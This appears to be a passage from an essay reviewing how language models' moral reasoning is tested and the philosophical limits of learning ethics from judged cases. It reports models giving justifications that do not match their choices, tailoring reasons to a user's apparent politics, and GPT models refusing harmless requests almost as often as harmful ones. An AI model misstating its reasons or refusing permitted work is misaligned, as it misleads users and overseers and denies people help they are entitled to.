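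| Model | Score of the model's ordinary answer | Share of philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The lists suggest that even small models have learned what tends to matter in cases like these. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model that can list considerations apparently can't always use them. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, but scored 18 points lower when it had to analyse the cases.

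Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Most of the difference comes from advice about how to reason or present an analysis, such as distinguishing facts from assumptions. If we count only points about consequences, duties, rights, autonomy and people's roles, the totals are nearly even, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

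Finally, they examined the wording of the philosophers' criteria. Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to include only what most good answers would contain, whatever line of argument those answers took. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

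Whether this corrected the test or just made it easier depends on what the rewriting removed. Zhu and Lazar mention criteria that insisted on a phrase like "suitable and humane", which seem fair to relax. They also mention criteria that required an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affects the overall reasoning. Someone who wants to test reasoning may think the explanation is the important part. The revised test also hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scores 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2.

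Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 60 or 70 per cent means little without a human score on the same task. Chiu and colleagues' checks suggest what a human score might be. For 30 cases, they had experts write analyses of about 500 words, each arguing for an assigned conclusion. Two sets of analyses meant to be of high quality averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. A good human analysis evidently leaves out much of what the criteria cover, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

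### Changing one detail

Researchers can test which details of a case produce a model's answer by changing one detail and seeing whether the answer changes. A score on a fixed set of cases doesn't show this. May gives UAB the example of lying to your spouse, which is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should take the party into account but ignore the day of the week.

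Evidence on whether irrelevant details affect models' moral reasoning is mixed. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Lazar reports a more favourable result from his own research group. The group generated over 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to identify the morally relevant features before and after adding distractions. The models identified much the same features in both versions. A very weak model did badly on the versions with distractions, so the distractions were not trivial.

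These findings can both be right, because Shaw and colleagues measured judgements while Lazar's group measured lists of features. A model could list a broken promise in both versions of a case and still give it less weight in the version that also mentions a sad song on the radio. The song would then be an attenuator, in the sense used earlier, although nothing about it should make the promise matter less.

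*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra deliberation made models' verdicts only slightly more stable. To find out why, the researchers examined thinking traces from three models on 1,200 scenarios, looking for places where a model checked its conclusion against the facts or considered another interpretation.

Lazar's group has also tested details that should make a difference. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that differ only in the amount of some good or bad thing. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A model that ranks saving ten lives above saving one should choose ten lives over preserving a famous painting, for example, at least as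 often as it chooses one life over the painting. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for this kind of coherence. GLM 4.5 Base, a text predictor that has not been further trained to act as an assistant, scored 10 per cent.

The models that ranked the ladders correctly recognised that more lives are better. They could therefore still fail to apply that ranking when they compared each statement with something else, and the number of lives might not move their choices in the right direction.

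Another of the group's experiments tested what this report calls disablers. A rule against something is normally a reason not to do it, but perhaps not if the rule is absurd or its makers had no authority to make it. Lazar, Pattison and Manuali asked models for help getting round such rules in cases where helping would harm nobody, and also gave them control requests that a model should refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds of request at almost the same high rate. Grok also drew little distinction between them, but it was willing to help with many requests of both kinds. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. A test needs both kinds of request, because the GPT models would have looked excellent on the control requests alone.

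The models received all these cases as text. Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test that uses video filmed from a person's point of view, on which leading models scored far below people. Lazar thinks its multiple-choice questions often lack a clear right answer. His group has labelled 190 clips for a test that scores the model's own analysis instead, but it has no human results to compare with the models'.

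### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A model can respond to the right details and still give a false account of why it reached its verdict. Suppose a model permits someone to break a promise and gives saving a life as the reason. A researcher can remove the threat to that life and leave the rest of the case unchanged. If the model still permits breaking the promise, now on the grounds that the promise was trivial, its first explanation was at best incomplete. One such result wouldn't show that saving a life had played no role, since the model might have had two sufficient reasons. But if removing the stated reason hardly ever changed the verdict, we would have little reason to believe the model's explanations.

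*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares what 13 models chose with how they justified it. The researchers classified the justifications using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral thinking, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, regardless of their size or how the researchers phrased the instructions. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. Some models also gave justifications that did not match the acts they chose.

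The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training gives models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people, although they describe this as an inference from correlations, not a proven cause. High-stage language alone is weak evidence of moral ventriloquism, because models learn from written text, and writers probably justify themselves in loftier terms than people do in an interview. The gap between justification and choice in some models is stronger evidence, because their stated reasons don't support what they did.

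*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar earlier findings. Researchers have found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements on concrete cases. They have also found that models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a model defends the same verdict by appealing to fairness when the user seems progressive and to loyalty when the user seems conservative, the reason it gives depends on something other than the case.

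Reading a model's thinking trace doesn't settle whether its answer depended on that trace. Chiu and colleagues compared the scores of 14 models' traces with those of their final answers. After a correction for length, the correlation was 0.47, which was not quite statistically significant, and without the correction it was 0.21. Even a perfect correlation would show only that models with good traces also give good answers.

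Researchers can also examine a model's internal numerical values, as Guarini did with his network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work in which a simple linear method could extract moral foundations, broad categories such as care and fairness, from the values in a model's middle layers. The information is therefore present in the model, but the model's verdict may not depend on it. Testing that would require altering the values that represent fairness and checking whether the verdict changed in cases where fairness matters but not in others.

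### Steering a model with a collection of cases

Cases can also help to decide how a model should behave. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose building collections of judged cases to use alongside general principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless". They started with legal advice, where a model has to decide how far to answer a question that might need a lawyer. Their process has four steps:

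1. Collect realistic questions. They gathered 33, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should include.
2. Ask experts what matters. In six workshops in August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and named the facts that affected their view. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.
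3. Vary those facts. GPT-4 wrote new versions of each question along one of these dimensions. The advertisers collect no data in one version, collect their own in another and share it with the company in a third.
4. Ask the public. Crowdworkers rate five kinds of response to each case, from refusing to answer to giving specific facts, for how appropriate and how harmful they are. They can also correct details that make no sense.

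A model could then look up the closest cases in the collection when it gets a new question. Because the collection is separate from the model, people can use it with a different model, and a community with other values can make its own.

The named dimensions are an advantage over Delphi's training data. If people approve of a specific answer in one version of the game company's question but not in another, we have some idea of which fact changed their judgment. But GPT-4 also reworded the rest of the question. The company is "successful" in one version and "prominent" in another, and the owner's final question changes too. Given how much a change of labels affected the models that Oh and Demberg discuss, a test on these versions might measure the effect of the wording as well as that of the advertisers' conduct.

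The crowdworkers' ratings also come without reasons. If they prefer a refusal when the company sells data and has children among its users, we can't tell from the ratings whether a refusal is also appropriate in a later case where the company has child users but doesn't sell data. Horty's result model has the same weakness, because it too leaves out the reasons behind a decision. Researchers could easily ask each crowdworker which dimension decided the matter for her.

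Feng and colleagues describe how to build a collection of cases but leave testing it on different models to later work. They had already begun to involve experts in medicine and mental health when they wrote. MoReBench has since shown that experts can write criteria for what matters in a thousand cases, and these criteria supply some of the reasons that the ratings lack. Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench as a test, but Lazar also sees such criteria as a resource for training better moral reasoners.

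### Cases the model may have met before

A model's scores on cases it was trained on are little evidence of how it would do on others. Chiu and colleagues kept half of their cases private to keep developers from training on them. Keeping the text secret isn't enough, however, because a model's training data may include a lot about similar cases. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, who wrote the *Nature* roadmap, call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

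Philosophers have been writing about the violinist case since 1971. A language model's training data probably includes the case, the standard objections to it and many variations, so even an excellent analysis could be mostly recall. A stable verdict wouldn't rule out recall, since a memorised answer is stable too. A verdict that changed when you had volunteered to help the violinist wouldn't rule it out either, because that version may also be in the training data. Failures are easier to interpret. If a model's verdict changes when only the labels of the options change, moral reasons didn't produce the change, whatever the training data contained.

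Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial cases that the models haven't seen. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might mistake this for incest and condemn it on grounds that don't apply. The most useful cases look like a familiar one but differ in the feature that justified the familiar verdict, so that recall and reasoning lead to different answers.

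It is hard to know whether a case is new to a language model, though. Guarini could specify exactly how his test cases differed from the ones used to train his network. A researcher who invents a case for a language model usually can't search all of its training data, and can only estimate how similar the closest training case is.

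## Do verdicts on cases settle what an agent should do?

Suppose researchers could write moral cases that were certainly not in a language model's training data, and the model still gave the same verdicts as thoughtful people. A hospital that consulted the model would then know what such people think about its cases, but that would not settle whether the hospital should follow the model's advice. The same problem arises for any system that takes its guidance from judged cases, including Guarini's network, GenEth and a robot that follows precedents. There are four main objections to inferring what an agent should do from verdicts on cases.

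### From what people judge to what ought to be done

One objection relies on a point usually credited to David Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is:

1. A set of labelled cases records what certain people judged about them.
2. Nothing about what ought to be done follows from facts alone, including facts about what people judge.
3. So nothing about what an agent ought to do follows from the labelled cases alone.

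Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) illustrate the second premise in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* with the argument that few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical. Lying might be ethical for some other reason, but not because it is common.

We could try to close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that a moral conclusion would then follow, but they think the premise is bad. Most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too. And people don't want to share all the values they observe in others, so it is odd to want a machine to share them. This argument counts more against copying what people do than against copying their verdicts. Someone who pads her expense claims may still judge that padding them is wrong, and a machine trained on her verdict would learn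 to condemn it.

Counting votes doesn't settle what an agent should do either. The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. Some of the researchers behind it later proposed using the answers to automate such decisions. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the proposal as assuming that the right option is the one with the most points in a Borda count, which scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. They reply that majorities can vote for injustice. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837, for example, voted by 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

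The best reply to the objection is that considered judgements, which people make calmly and without a personal stake, are evidence about what is right and do not define it. Anderson and Anderson take this view from Ross, who called the moral convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics". *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (Arridge, 2025) gives an example of a judgement counting against a theory. Suppose a colleague claims that we ought to do whatever keeps our trainers dry. You describe Beryl, who can save a drowning child by wading into a shallow pond. Your colleague agrees that Beryl ought to save the child, so must give up that claim.

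Arridge points out that the datum here is the proposition that Beryl ought to save the child, not the fact that two people believe it. The proposition already contains an "ought", so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't prevent a moral conclusion from following from it. But we still need a reason to accept the proposition, and people's belief in it is a good reason only if they are reliable judges.

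Whether a majority verdict is likely to be right depends on how reliable the individual judges are. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Surveying more people would bring both figures closer to 100 per cent.

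Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, doubt that even ethicists are reliable enough to train a machine. They cite experiments in which irrelevant details influenced people's moral intuitions, and research suggesting that ethicists do no better than other people. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite mainly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also argue that we build self-driving cars to avoid human error, so it makes little sense to train machines on human moral intuitions. But a driving error need not reflect bad moral judgment, since a tired driver who brakes too late may know perfectly well that she should stop.

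Arridge proposes collecting the verdicts of morally exemplary people as a remedy. This could improve the data, but it first requires deciding who is exemplary, which is also a moral judgement.

Makin (2012) rejects the comparison with evidence altogether in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*. Paw-prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they aren't the reason it is there. When we defend a moral claim, we give the reason it is true. Telling Jones a certain story would be wrong, for instance, because it would hurt her feelings. According to Makin, people respond to a moral claim by asking "Why?" and never "How do you know?"

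"Never" seems too strong. If a friend with excellent judgement tells me that a contract is unfair, I have some evidence that it is unfair before I learn why. But Makin is right that such evidence leaves out the reason, so a machine could have excellent evidence that an act is wrong without being able to explain why.

The reply also assumes that there are moral truths for the verdicts to be evidence of. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, note that some philosophers deny this. Emotivists think moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists think they are all false. Someone who holds such a view might say that matching public opinion is the best a machine can do. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, largely accepts this, but objects that researchers often present a measure of public opinion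 as a measure of how ethical a machine is.

### Many rules fit the same verdicts

Now suppose that every label is correct. In the earlier example of cases with five yes-or-no features, a learner who knew 31 of the 32 verdicts could not infer the last one without assuming a pattern. A real collection leaves far more open. If we label 10 of the cases, each of the other 22 can still go either way, so 2²² = 4,194,304 ways of judging them fit the labels. For any unlabelled case, exactly half of these make the act permissible. The objection is as follows:

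1. Any incomplete set of labelled cases fits many rules that disagree about the remaining cases.
2. The labels alone give us no ground for preferring one of these rules to another.
3. So the labels alone do not settle the remaining cases.

Collecting more labels is of limited help, because each new feature doubles the number of possible cases. With 21 features, there are 2,097,152 possible cases. The 1.7 million judgements in Delphi's training collection would leave nearly 400,000 of them unlabelled, even if every judgement concerned a different case.

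A defender of learning from cases can answer that learners don't treat all rules as equally likely. They prefer simple ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give this preference a precise form. A learner starts with a probability for each complete set of answers, called a prior, and the length of a set's description in bits is

length = −log₂(probability).

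Qiu and colleagues study methods by which language models improve their answers without outside feedback. They argue that these methods amount to searching for a set of answers that are easy to predict from one another. A more probable set has a shorter description. The model's prior, learned in its original training on text, guides the search.

A pair of well-known cases shows what this preference can do in ethics. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the man. Suppose that a learner has labels only for cases like Switch and considers two rules:

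| Rule | Prior probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the act with fewer deaths | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The same, unless the act uses someone as a means | 1/64 | 6 bits |

Both rules fit the labels, and the learner selects the shorter one, so it would push the man. The learner counts the exception in the second rule only as three extra bits, though a Kantian may consider it the most important moral fact about the two cases.

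A language model might well make the opposite choice, because its training data contains so much about trolleys that it gives the exception a high probability. For such a model, simplicity depends on what people tend to write. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the prior closest to the process that produced the correct answers. If people's verdicts count as the correct answers, the guarantee is about predicting those verdicts. It helps explain why learners do well on new cases, but it doesn't show that the verdicts they predict are right.

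Simplicity may be a sign of truth in ethics, as many scientists think it is in physics. But ethics lacks the measurements that physicists use to test a simple law. We can test a simple moral principle only against more moral judgements, and some of those count against simplicity. Ross, for example, thought that we have several basic duties and that no single formula ranks them.

A preference among rules is a moral one if it rests on a moral reason. For example, we reject a rule that treats Jack and Jill differently because a name is no reason to treat someone worse. The rule without names is usually shorter too, but its length isn't what makes it fair. Moral assumptions can rule out many possible rules. Suppose we know which way each of the five features counts, and we assume that adding a feature in favour of an act, or removing one against it, never makes a permissible act impermissible.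 Only 7,581 of the 4,294,967,296 ways to judge the 32 cases satisfy that assumption. A holist would reject it, and we cannot use the labels to show that she is wrong about unlabelled cases.

### Someone chose and described the cases

In the five-feature example, somebody had already decided which features to record. This gives rise to another objection:

1. Before anyone labels a case, someone has to choose it and decide which facts to mention.
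2. In doing so, they treat the facts they mention as possibly relevant and leave out the rest.
3. So the labels depend on an earlier judgement about relevance, which they did not supply.

The Moral Machine's designers varied whether the possible victims were men or women, fit or less fit, and of higher or lower social status. Each scenario offered only two outcomes, so a visitor couldn't answer that a car should ignore people's status. We can learn a lot from the nearly 40 million responses about which victims people prefer to spare, but the designers decided to ask about status before collecting any of them.

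Describing a real situation can be harder than judging it. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix reports that the car's software apparently kept changing its classification of her among a vehicle, a person and another object, and had no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. The car clearly should have stopped for her, but even a perfect set of verdicts on whom to spare would not have helped, because the software didn't reliably identify her as a person.

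LaCroix and Luccioni add that no collection of cases can include every situation a machine may meet. Rare situations are the hardest to collect, but a self-driving car will meet some of them after enough hours on the road. Its mistakes in an unfamiliar situation can kill someone, whereas a chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose the game.

LaCroix objects more specifically to using philosophers' dilemmas as benchmarks, which are test cases with a way of scoring the answers. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion. People have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion, so it is easier to notice which features of a case affect their intuitions. Philosophers then vary the case until the intuition changes and look for an explanation. The explanation has the form "if your intuitions are like this, then this is why". LaCroix concludes that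 dilemmas have no right answer by design, and that scoring a machine by its answers to them is a category mistake.

LaCroix is right about what Foot was doing, and right that a majority's answer to a trolley case does not establish the correct answer. But the claim that such dilemmas have "no right answer by design" goes too far. Schechter observes in *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief* that a moral question can be difficult and still have an answer. Some thought experiments even depend on a clear verdict. Thomson's argument about abortion would fail if readers had no idea whether you may unplug yourself from the violinist. LaCroix also accepts that dilemmas could test machines if we had established which moral theory is correct, and the real difficulty is that there is no agreed set of correct answers.

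Some researchers use dilemmas without an answer key. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which a model gives verdicts on 200 highly ambiguous scenarios and then answers critical questions about them. The score depends on how well the model defends its verdict, not on which verdict it gives. Zhu and Lazar likewise recommend that future tests allow for more than one reasonable way to work through a case. Researchers can use tests like these without assuming a right answer, though someone still has to choose the scenarios.

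The best reply to the general objection is that labels can reveal mistakes in the designer's choice of features, as they do when GenEth detects a contradiction. A designer who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will describe both Switch and Footbridge as a choice between one death and five, and then find that people accept one act and reject the other. If both verdicts are right, her description omits something morally relevant. But she would not have discovered this from a collection without Footbridge or a similar case.

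### When a verdict and a principle conflict

Instead of adding a feature, the designer could keep her principle that fewer deaths are always better and conclude that people are wrong about Footbridge. Her collection of cases doesn't rule this out, which leads to the last objection:

1. A verdict on one case can conflict with a principle that fits the verdicts on many others.
2. To remove the conflict, we must revise at least one of them.
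3. The cases do not determine which to revise.
4. So, when there is such a conflict, the cases do not settle what to do.

Computers are good at detecting some conflicts of this sort. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract moral dilemmas from classic novels and translate the facts and two duties of each one into logic. A program then checked that the facts were consistent with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Passing establishes that no act fulfils both duties as described, but it has no bearing on which duty should take priority.

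Reflective equilibrium is the best-known answer to the objection. The philosopher John Rawls gave this name to the state we reach by revising our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. We may change a principle if it conflicts with a judgement we are very sure of, or give up a judgement we are unsure of if it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a broader version, which also includes background theories from fields such as psychology. Support for these theories should be largely independent of the moral views they help to test. Suppose psychologists found that people object to killing the man on the footbridge only when they imagine touching him, and don't object to dropping him through a trapdoor. Few of us think touch matters that much, so we would have some reason to distrust the verdict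 that killing him is wrong. If people objected to the trapdoor as well, the verdict would count more strongly against the principle.

Makin would settle most conflicts in advance by rejecting any summarising principle that contradicts a strongly held verdict. This works well for Beryl and the trainers, but badly if people hold a verdict strongly because of prejudice, as many supporters of the Pennsylvania vote presumably did. Sometimes a conflict can be resolved without rejecting either side. People who risk their lives for strangers often say they had to, whereas most of us think such acts are optional. Arridge accepts both verdicts by arguing that morality requires more of people the more virtuous they are. Whether that is better than rejecting one of the verdicts is a hard moral question.

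Guarini thinks similarity between cases can support a modest kind of coherence. Someone who agrees that the violinist case and the pregnancy are alike in the ways that matter should either judge them alike or point to a difference that justifies judging them differently. This requirement is local because it concerns only the few cases under discussion. Two people can satisfy it and still disagree if one thinks the similarities outweigh the differences and the other thinks the reverse.

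Global coherence would require all our cases and verdicts to fit together. Guarini argues that we can't reason this way. With 100 cases, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 statements of the form "*X* is more similar to *Y* than to *Z*". A truth table to check whether they are all consistent would need 2^1,000,000 lines. Even 100 such statements would need 2^100, or about 10^30, lines, which is far more than the universe's age in seconds (about 10^17).

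This particular check is easier than these numbers suggest. If similarity is distance, each statement means that one distance is smaller than another. A computer can link every smaller distance to the larger one and look for a loop, like the one in Dove's example of the beers. This takes about a million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The check becomes much harder once we add principles, goals and beliefs with complicated logical connections, because no known method is fast for every such collection. Qiu and colleagues also find that a direct search for the most coherent set of answers is intractable. Their method approximates it by repeatedly picking one question and choosing a new answer in light of all the others.

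Guarini has another argument, which doesn't depend on computing power. Even if a machine could calculate that permitting a disputed act makes our verdicts more coherent than forbidding it, he doubts that we would find this result useful on its own. We would also want to know which cases resemble the disputed one, and why the differences don't matter. A lawyer may appeal to any past case, but she has to choose few enough for the court to examine.

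Coherence can also improve while judgement does not. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, on their dilemmas. It wrote several arguments about each one, compared them in pairs and learned from its own preferences. They then tested it on other material:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
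| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options but slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable, and it still agreed with both sides of the same quarrel almost as often as before. This shows that a designer can't infer better judgement from steadier verdicts. It doesn't show that coherence never helps, because this is one small model and finding the moral of a fable isn't the same as knowing what to do.

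### From easy cases to difficult ones

Schechter gives reasons to doubt that we can train and test a machine on easy cases and then trust it with difficult ones, as we might want to do if people disagree about the difficult ones. His easy questions include whether to set a cat on fire and whether to save a child from drowning. One of his difficult questions is whether to send your child to a public or a private school when you know all the facts but some favor each choice.

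Schechter thinks that in some easy cases we can go straight from the facts to a verdict. If an act will obviously cause great suffering and the alternatives won't, we can justifiably conclude that there is something wrong with it. In a difficult case, he argues, a belief formed this way is unjustified. The thinker needs some appreciation, perhaps only tacit, of which considerations matter and how they bear on the choice. He supports this only by reflecting on examples, but the school example is persuasive. A parent who read all the facts and found herself believing she should choose the private school, without weighing anything, would have little reason to trust that belief.

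Schechter allows an exception when someone's gut reactions have proved right across some range of cases. We may then be justified in trusting them within that range. This seems to favour a machine with a long record of success, but a record on easy cases may not show much about how it would do on difficult ones. Suppose each reason has a positive weight and, in each training case, all the reasons favour one option. Any positive weights will then give the right verdicts. A machine could get a million such cases right without having learned how much a promise matters compared with a patient's fall.

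Easy cases with reasons on both sides are more informative. If a murderer asks where his next victim is hiding, you obviously shouldn't tell him, so saving a life must outweigh honesty there. But we can't learn from this case how large a harm must be to justify a lie. For that, we need labels for cases where the reasons are more evenly balanced, and people are less reliable and disagree more about those. A track record on difficult cases would be better evidence, but we could establish one only if we already knew the right answers.

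### Are cases insufficient or useless?

Someone might draw a weaker or a stronger conclusion from these objections. The weaker is that verdicts on cases are not enough to settle what an agent should do. The stronger is that verdicts don't help at all, so a machine's designers should ignore them.

The objections support the weaker conclusion, that labels alone don't settle what an agent should do. Each concerns something the labels can't supply, such as a reason to trust the people who gave them or a way to decide which of two conflicting judgements to revise. The objections don't support the stronger conclusion, that the labels are useless, just as needing a reason to trust a thermometer's readings doesn't make the thermometer useless.

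It would be easier to defend the stronger conclusion if designers had a way to work out what to do without relying on verdicts. Hooker and Kim propose one. They start from the reasons for an act, and require that the agent can rationally believe that those reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting in the same way. In symbols, if *C* stands for agent *a*'s reasons and *A* for the act, the plan to do *A* because of *C* must satisfy

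◇*P*(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))).

Here ◇ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, *P* means that what follows is physically possible, and ⇒ means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the act. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock the watches up and I couldn't get away with it, so my plan fails the test.

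The result depends on how we describe the agent's reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. His plan passes, because so few drivers are ever in that position that all of them could do the same without provoking a crackdown. Hooker and Kim reply that this is probably not his real reason. If he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his reason is that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails. They had to compare the two cases to find the right description of his reason. The comparison doesn't require a moral verdict, but without it the wrong plan could pass their test.

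Hooker and Kim do rely on a moral verdict when they criticise Anderson and Anderson's method of scoring duties. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, because this will raise its share price and benefit 10,000 people by one point each. To forbid this, the score for violating her autonomy must be −10,001 or lower. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. They reasonably object that the value of her autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would gain from violating it. The example works because readers already think the company must not frame her, even if they have never heard of Hooker and Kim's principle.

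The counting example is also evidence against the stronger conclusion. There are more than four billion ways of judging the 32 cases, and ten correct labels rule out 1,023 of every 1,024, leaving more than four million.

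## Does producing the right verdict count as moral reasoning?

Suppose a hospital owns a machine whose moral verdicts are always right. A nurse might enter that a patient's daughter wants to know his diagnosis, and the machine returns "you may tell her" or "you may not". The hospital would be wise to follow these verdicts. But the machine might work by looking up each case in a table, and few people would call that reasoning.

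Perfect verdicts would remove some of the usual reasons to care how a machine reaches them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* gives three purposes for testing whether a model relies on morally relevant considerations: predicting its behaviour, establishing how far the public should trust it, and justifying moral attributions. The hospital can trust its machine without looking inside, but it still wouldn't know whether to describe the machine as reasoning or to treat it as a moral agent.

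If the machine is right about every case anyone could describe, its verdict must change whenever a relevant fact makes a difference. It must forbid the nurse to tell the daughter if the patient's wish for privacy is decisive, allow it if he then consents, and give the same verdict whatever the day of the week. A long enough lookup table would do this too. Such a machine therefore has the right pattern of verdicts, even if it lacks something else.

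### Stating reasons

Moral reasoning might require the machine to give its reasons. Coetsee's *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes a teacher, Dez, whose student asks to do extra work for credit. Dez is inclined to refuse until she remembers that she let another failing student in the same class do it. She realises that fairness is at stake and infers that she has a moral reason to agree. She could explain this reasoning to a colleague.

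Many people who respond well to moral reasons can't do what Dez does. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this is stealing and therefore wrong. If someone asked Huck for his moral reasons, he could give only reasons against what he did. Yet many readers admire him, and Coetsee argues that he deserves their admiration only if he is somehow responding to the moral reasons for helping Jim.

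Stating reasons isn't sufficient either, since the hospital's table could include a justification next to each verdict. People also make up reasons after deciding, and language models sometimes give reasons that don't support what they chose.

### The moral Turing test and the Chinese room

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person in conversation. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if the interrogator can't identify it more often than by chance.

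This test favours machines that talk well about morality, and Huck might do badly at it. The three philosophers therefore also considered a comparative test, in which judges read what a person and a machine did and decide which behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than the person. The test's difficulty depends on who the person is, since a machine could behave better than a slave-catcher but worse than Huck. The hospital's machine should do well on the comparative test but might fail the conversational one, because an interrogator could recognise it by its lack of mistakes.

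Neither test examines how the machine reaches its answers. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, suggests why this might matter. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about hospital patients, he could give good moral advice without knowing that the questions concerned patients at all.

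Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Philosophers disagree about whether this defeats the reply. But someone who thinks the whole system understands Chinese could still deny that a system that only looked up complete answers would, even if its answers were correct.

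In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Allen discuss the Chinese room and take the practical view that designers can leave the question open, because equivalent behaviour is enough for their purposes. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, reject Wallach's use of "moral agent". They reserve the term for agents we can appropriately hold responsible, and they require such an agent to produce the right consequences for appropriate reasons and by appropriate means. The two sides could still agree that the hospital's machine does what its designers wanted and that it would make no sense to blame it if it broke down.

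### Acting for the right reasons

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes a reason why something happens from a reason for which someone acts. In the paper's example, if I miss a lecture because I overslept, my oversleeping explains why I missed it, but it isn't a reason for which I missed it. Likewise, a robot's programming and surroundings explain why it behaves as it does, but this doesn't yet show that the robot acts for any reason of its own.

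Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that machines can do so. They are concerned with autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without direct human control. Their first argument is about moral judgement:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
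2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

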